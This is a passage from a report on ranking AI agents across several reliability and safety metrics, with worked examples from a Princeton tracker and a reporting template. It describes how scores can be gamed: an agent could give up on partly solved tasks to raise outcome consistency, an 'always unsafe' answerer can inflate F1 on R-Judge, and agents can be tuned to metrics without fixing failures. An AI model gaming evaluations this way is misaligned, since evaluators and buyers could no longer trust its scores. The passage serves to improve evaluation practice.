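The researchers tried this on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, with seven older methods for sorting data into classes. The measures were accuracy, training time and prediction time. Accuracy often conflicts with speed, and only four of the 80 datasets had one of the patterns that guarantee a consistent order. Even so, 40 gave a full order and another 21 had a method that beat all the others. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist of fewer than seven methods, though some of these lists may have dropped only one. In HELM's results for MMLU, the second step helped much less often, finding a winner in only 140 of the 906 cases that had no consistent order.

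In the Princeton table, the first two steps fail because A, B and C form a majority cycle. The smallest group that meets the shortlist condition is A, B, C and F. F is included because it beats B.

Gordienko and colleagues suggest choosing within the group by whatever matters most in the application. If that is accuracy, C comes first with 80.0%, only one point ahead of B. The shortlist leaves out G because it loses too many pairwise comparisons, even though no agent dominates it. In other cases, the shortlist can include a system that another dominates. Suppose one measure ranks four systems W, X, Y, Z, a second ranks them X, Y, Z, W, and a third ranks them Y, Z, W, X. The majority results form a cycle through all four, so the shortlist keeps Z although Y beats it on every measure. An evaluator should remove such systems before publishing the list.

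The result also depends on which measures are counted. If the ten metrics that Princeton lists under consistency, predictability and robustness are counted separately, the procedure excludes only the last of the 15 agents. Several pairs of agents tie at five metrics each, and the tenth agent, which completes 27.6% of its tasks, beats C by five metrics to four. Shortlists work best with a few carefully chosen measures.

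### Gaming a published rule or a profile

When a scoring rule is published, developers can see which points are easiest to gain. Under Princeton's formula, for example, a task that an agent solves in three of five runs scores .04 for outcome consistency, while a task that it always fails scores 1. If 20 of an agent's 100 tasks were solved in three of five runs, the agent could give up on all 20 and gain about .19 on outcome consistency. Other things being equal, this would add .02 to its overall score, more than the gap between first and third place in the table, while its accuracy would fall by 12 percentage points. Princeton publishes accuracy next to the reliability scores, so an attentive reader would notice the drop, but someone who saw only the ranking would not.

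Wang and colleagues found an even simpler exploit in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 53% of the time. It gets

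$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times .527}{1 + .527} = .69$$

which beats five of the 21 real models with valid results. A second number, the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless, reveals the problem immediately, because the program scores zero.

It is better to publish the rule and keep the test questions private, as Artificial Analysis does for its 657 office workflows. Keeping the rule secret would prevent some gaming, but then no one could check it. Complicated rules offer less protection than they might seem to. Gordienko and colleagues proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under average rank, so no known method is fast in every case. But they point out that a developer may still easily find a good strategy for a particular leaderboard.

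A ranking is more vulnerable than a profile to gaming by developers who want to come first, but a profile makes it easier to advertise a single impressive score. Even the last agent on Princeton's tracker, with an accuracy of 16.7%, could truthfully claim a perfect score for handling tool faults. Developers can also tune an agent to each published metric without fixing the underlying failures, a danger that Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge for their own metrics. Publishing a default ranking with the profile beside it limits both gaming for first place and selective advertising, provided that readers look at the profile.

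### Starting from the use

The right format depends on who will act on the result and whether anyone can catch an error before it does harm. An evaluator can work through these questions in order:

1. Does the decision need an order at all? If it is only about whether a system may be used, publish which systems pass and stop there.
2. Which tests resemble the work? Rank on those, and report the others separately.
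3. Which weaknesses would rule a system out? Apply these minimum standards before comparing the rest.
4. Can the user say how much of one measure is worth a given amount of another? With exact values, use a weighted score. With a range, use a partial order or tiers. With neither, use the majority shortlist.
5. Which places survive a check for reversals? Treat systems that easily swap places as tied, and test the remaining candidates on the user's own tasks.

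For an agent that works unattended, the second and third questions matter most. An airline choosing a customer service agent would rank agents on the airline tasks, where F does far better than on GAIA. But Princeton gives F a lower safety score on the airline tasks (.96) than on GAIA (1.00). If the airline required a safety score of at least .98, F would pass on its average over the two benchmarks but fail on the airline tasks. The airline should therefore use the airline tasks for its minimum standards as well as its ranking.

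When a person reviews an assistant's work, most errors waste time rather than cause harm, so one team can reasonably trade them off in a single score. The best weights depend on how people review the work. If they check everything, accuracy matters most and C is a good choice. If they check only low-confidence answers, they need an agent whose confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. On Princeton's measure of discrimination, where guessing scores .5, A scores .75 and C scores .54. For the same effort, reviewers would find a larger share of A's errors than of C's, even though A makes more errors.

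A regulator setting a threshold doesn't need a ranking, and ranking the systems that pass could suggest differences the tests can't support. The regulator should publish how close each system came to the threshold and how uncertain the measurement is. Rabanser and colleagues warn against treating good reliability scores as sufficient for deployment. An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

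A public comparison has readers with all of these uses, so tiers and a full profile suit it best, ideally with a tool that lets readers set their own minimum standards and weights. If the operator also names a leader, it should say which weights would put a different system first.

### A reporting template

Wang and colleagues recommend publishing every safety score with an explanation of what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that evaluators should report a model's accuracy and abstention rate together for each type of problem, and check calibration separately. If two models are each right on 85% of the questions they answer, but one abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%, they give about 81 and 51 right answers per 100 questions. Evaluators should count refusals on safety grounds separately, because these don't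 show that a model recognised a gap in its knowledge.

The template below follows this advice and adds the information a reader needs to check or change the order. It includes example entries for agents A to H.

| Item | Entry for the Princeton table |
|---|---|
| Intended use | General comparison for buyers with different needs |
| Systems and date | Eight of the 15 agents on the tracker, 25 November 2026 |
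| Tests | 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks, five runs each |
| Measures in the order | Consistency, predictability and robustness |
| Not tested | Adversarial attacks and abstention |
| Minimum standards | None applied; a safety minimum of .98 would remove B, G and H |
| Rule | One agent ranks above another if it scores at least as high under all weights of a fifth or more per measure |
| Result | A, B, C; then D, E, F; then G, H |
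| Order within tiers | B above C; no other pair ranked |
| Least secure comparisons | Within tiers, B above C, which any rise in C's robustness would undo; between tiers, C above D, which a change of .005 in C's consistency could undo |
| Largest known reversal | F is second on the airline tasks and seventh on GAIA |
| Full profile | Every metric for each benchmark, with accuracy and safety alongside |
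| Changes since the last version | Corrected formula for outcome consistency; repaired leaks of GAIA answers |
| Next test | Date, and whether the questions will be new |
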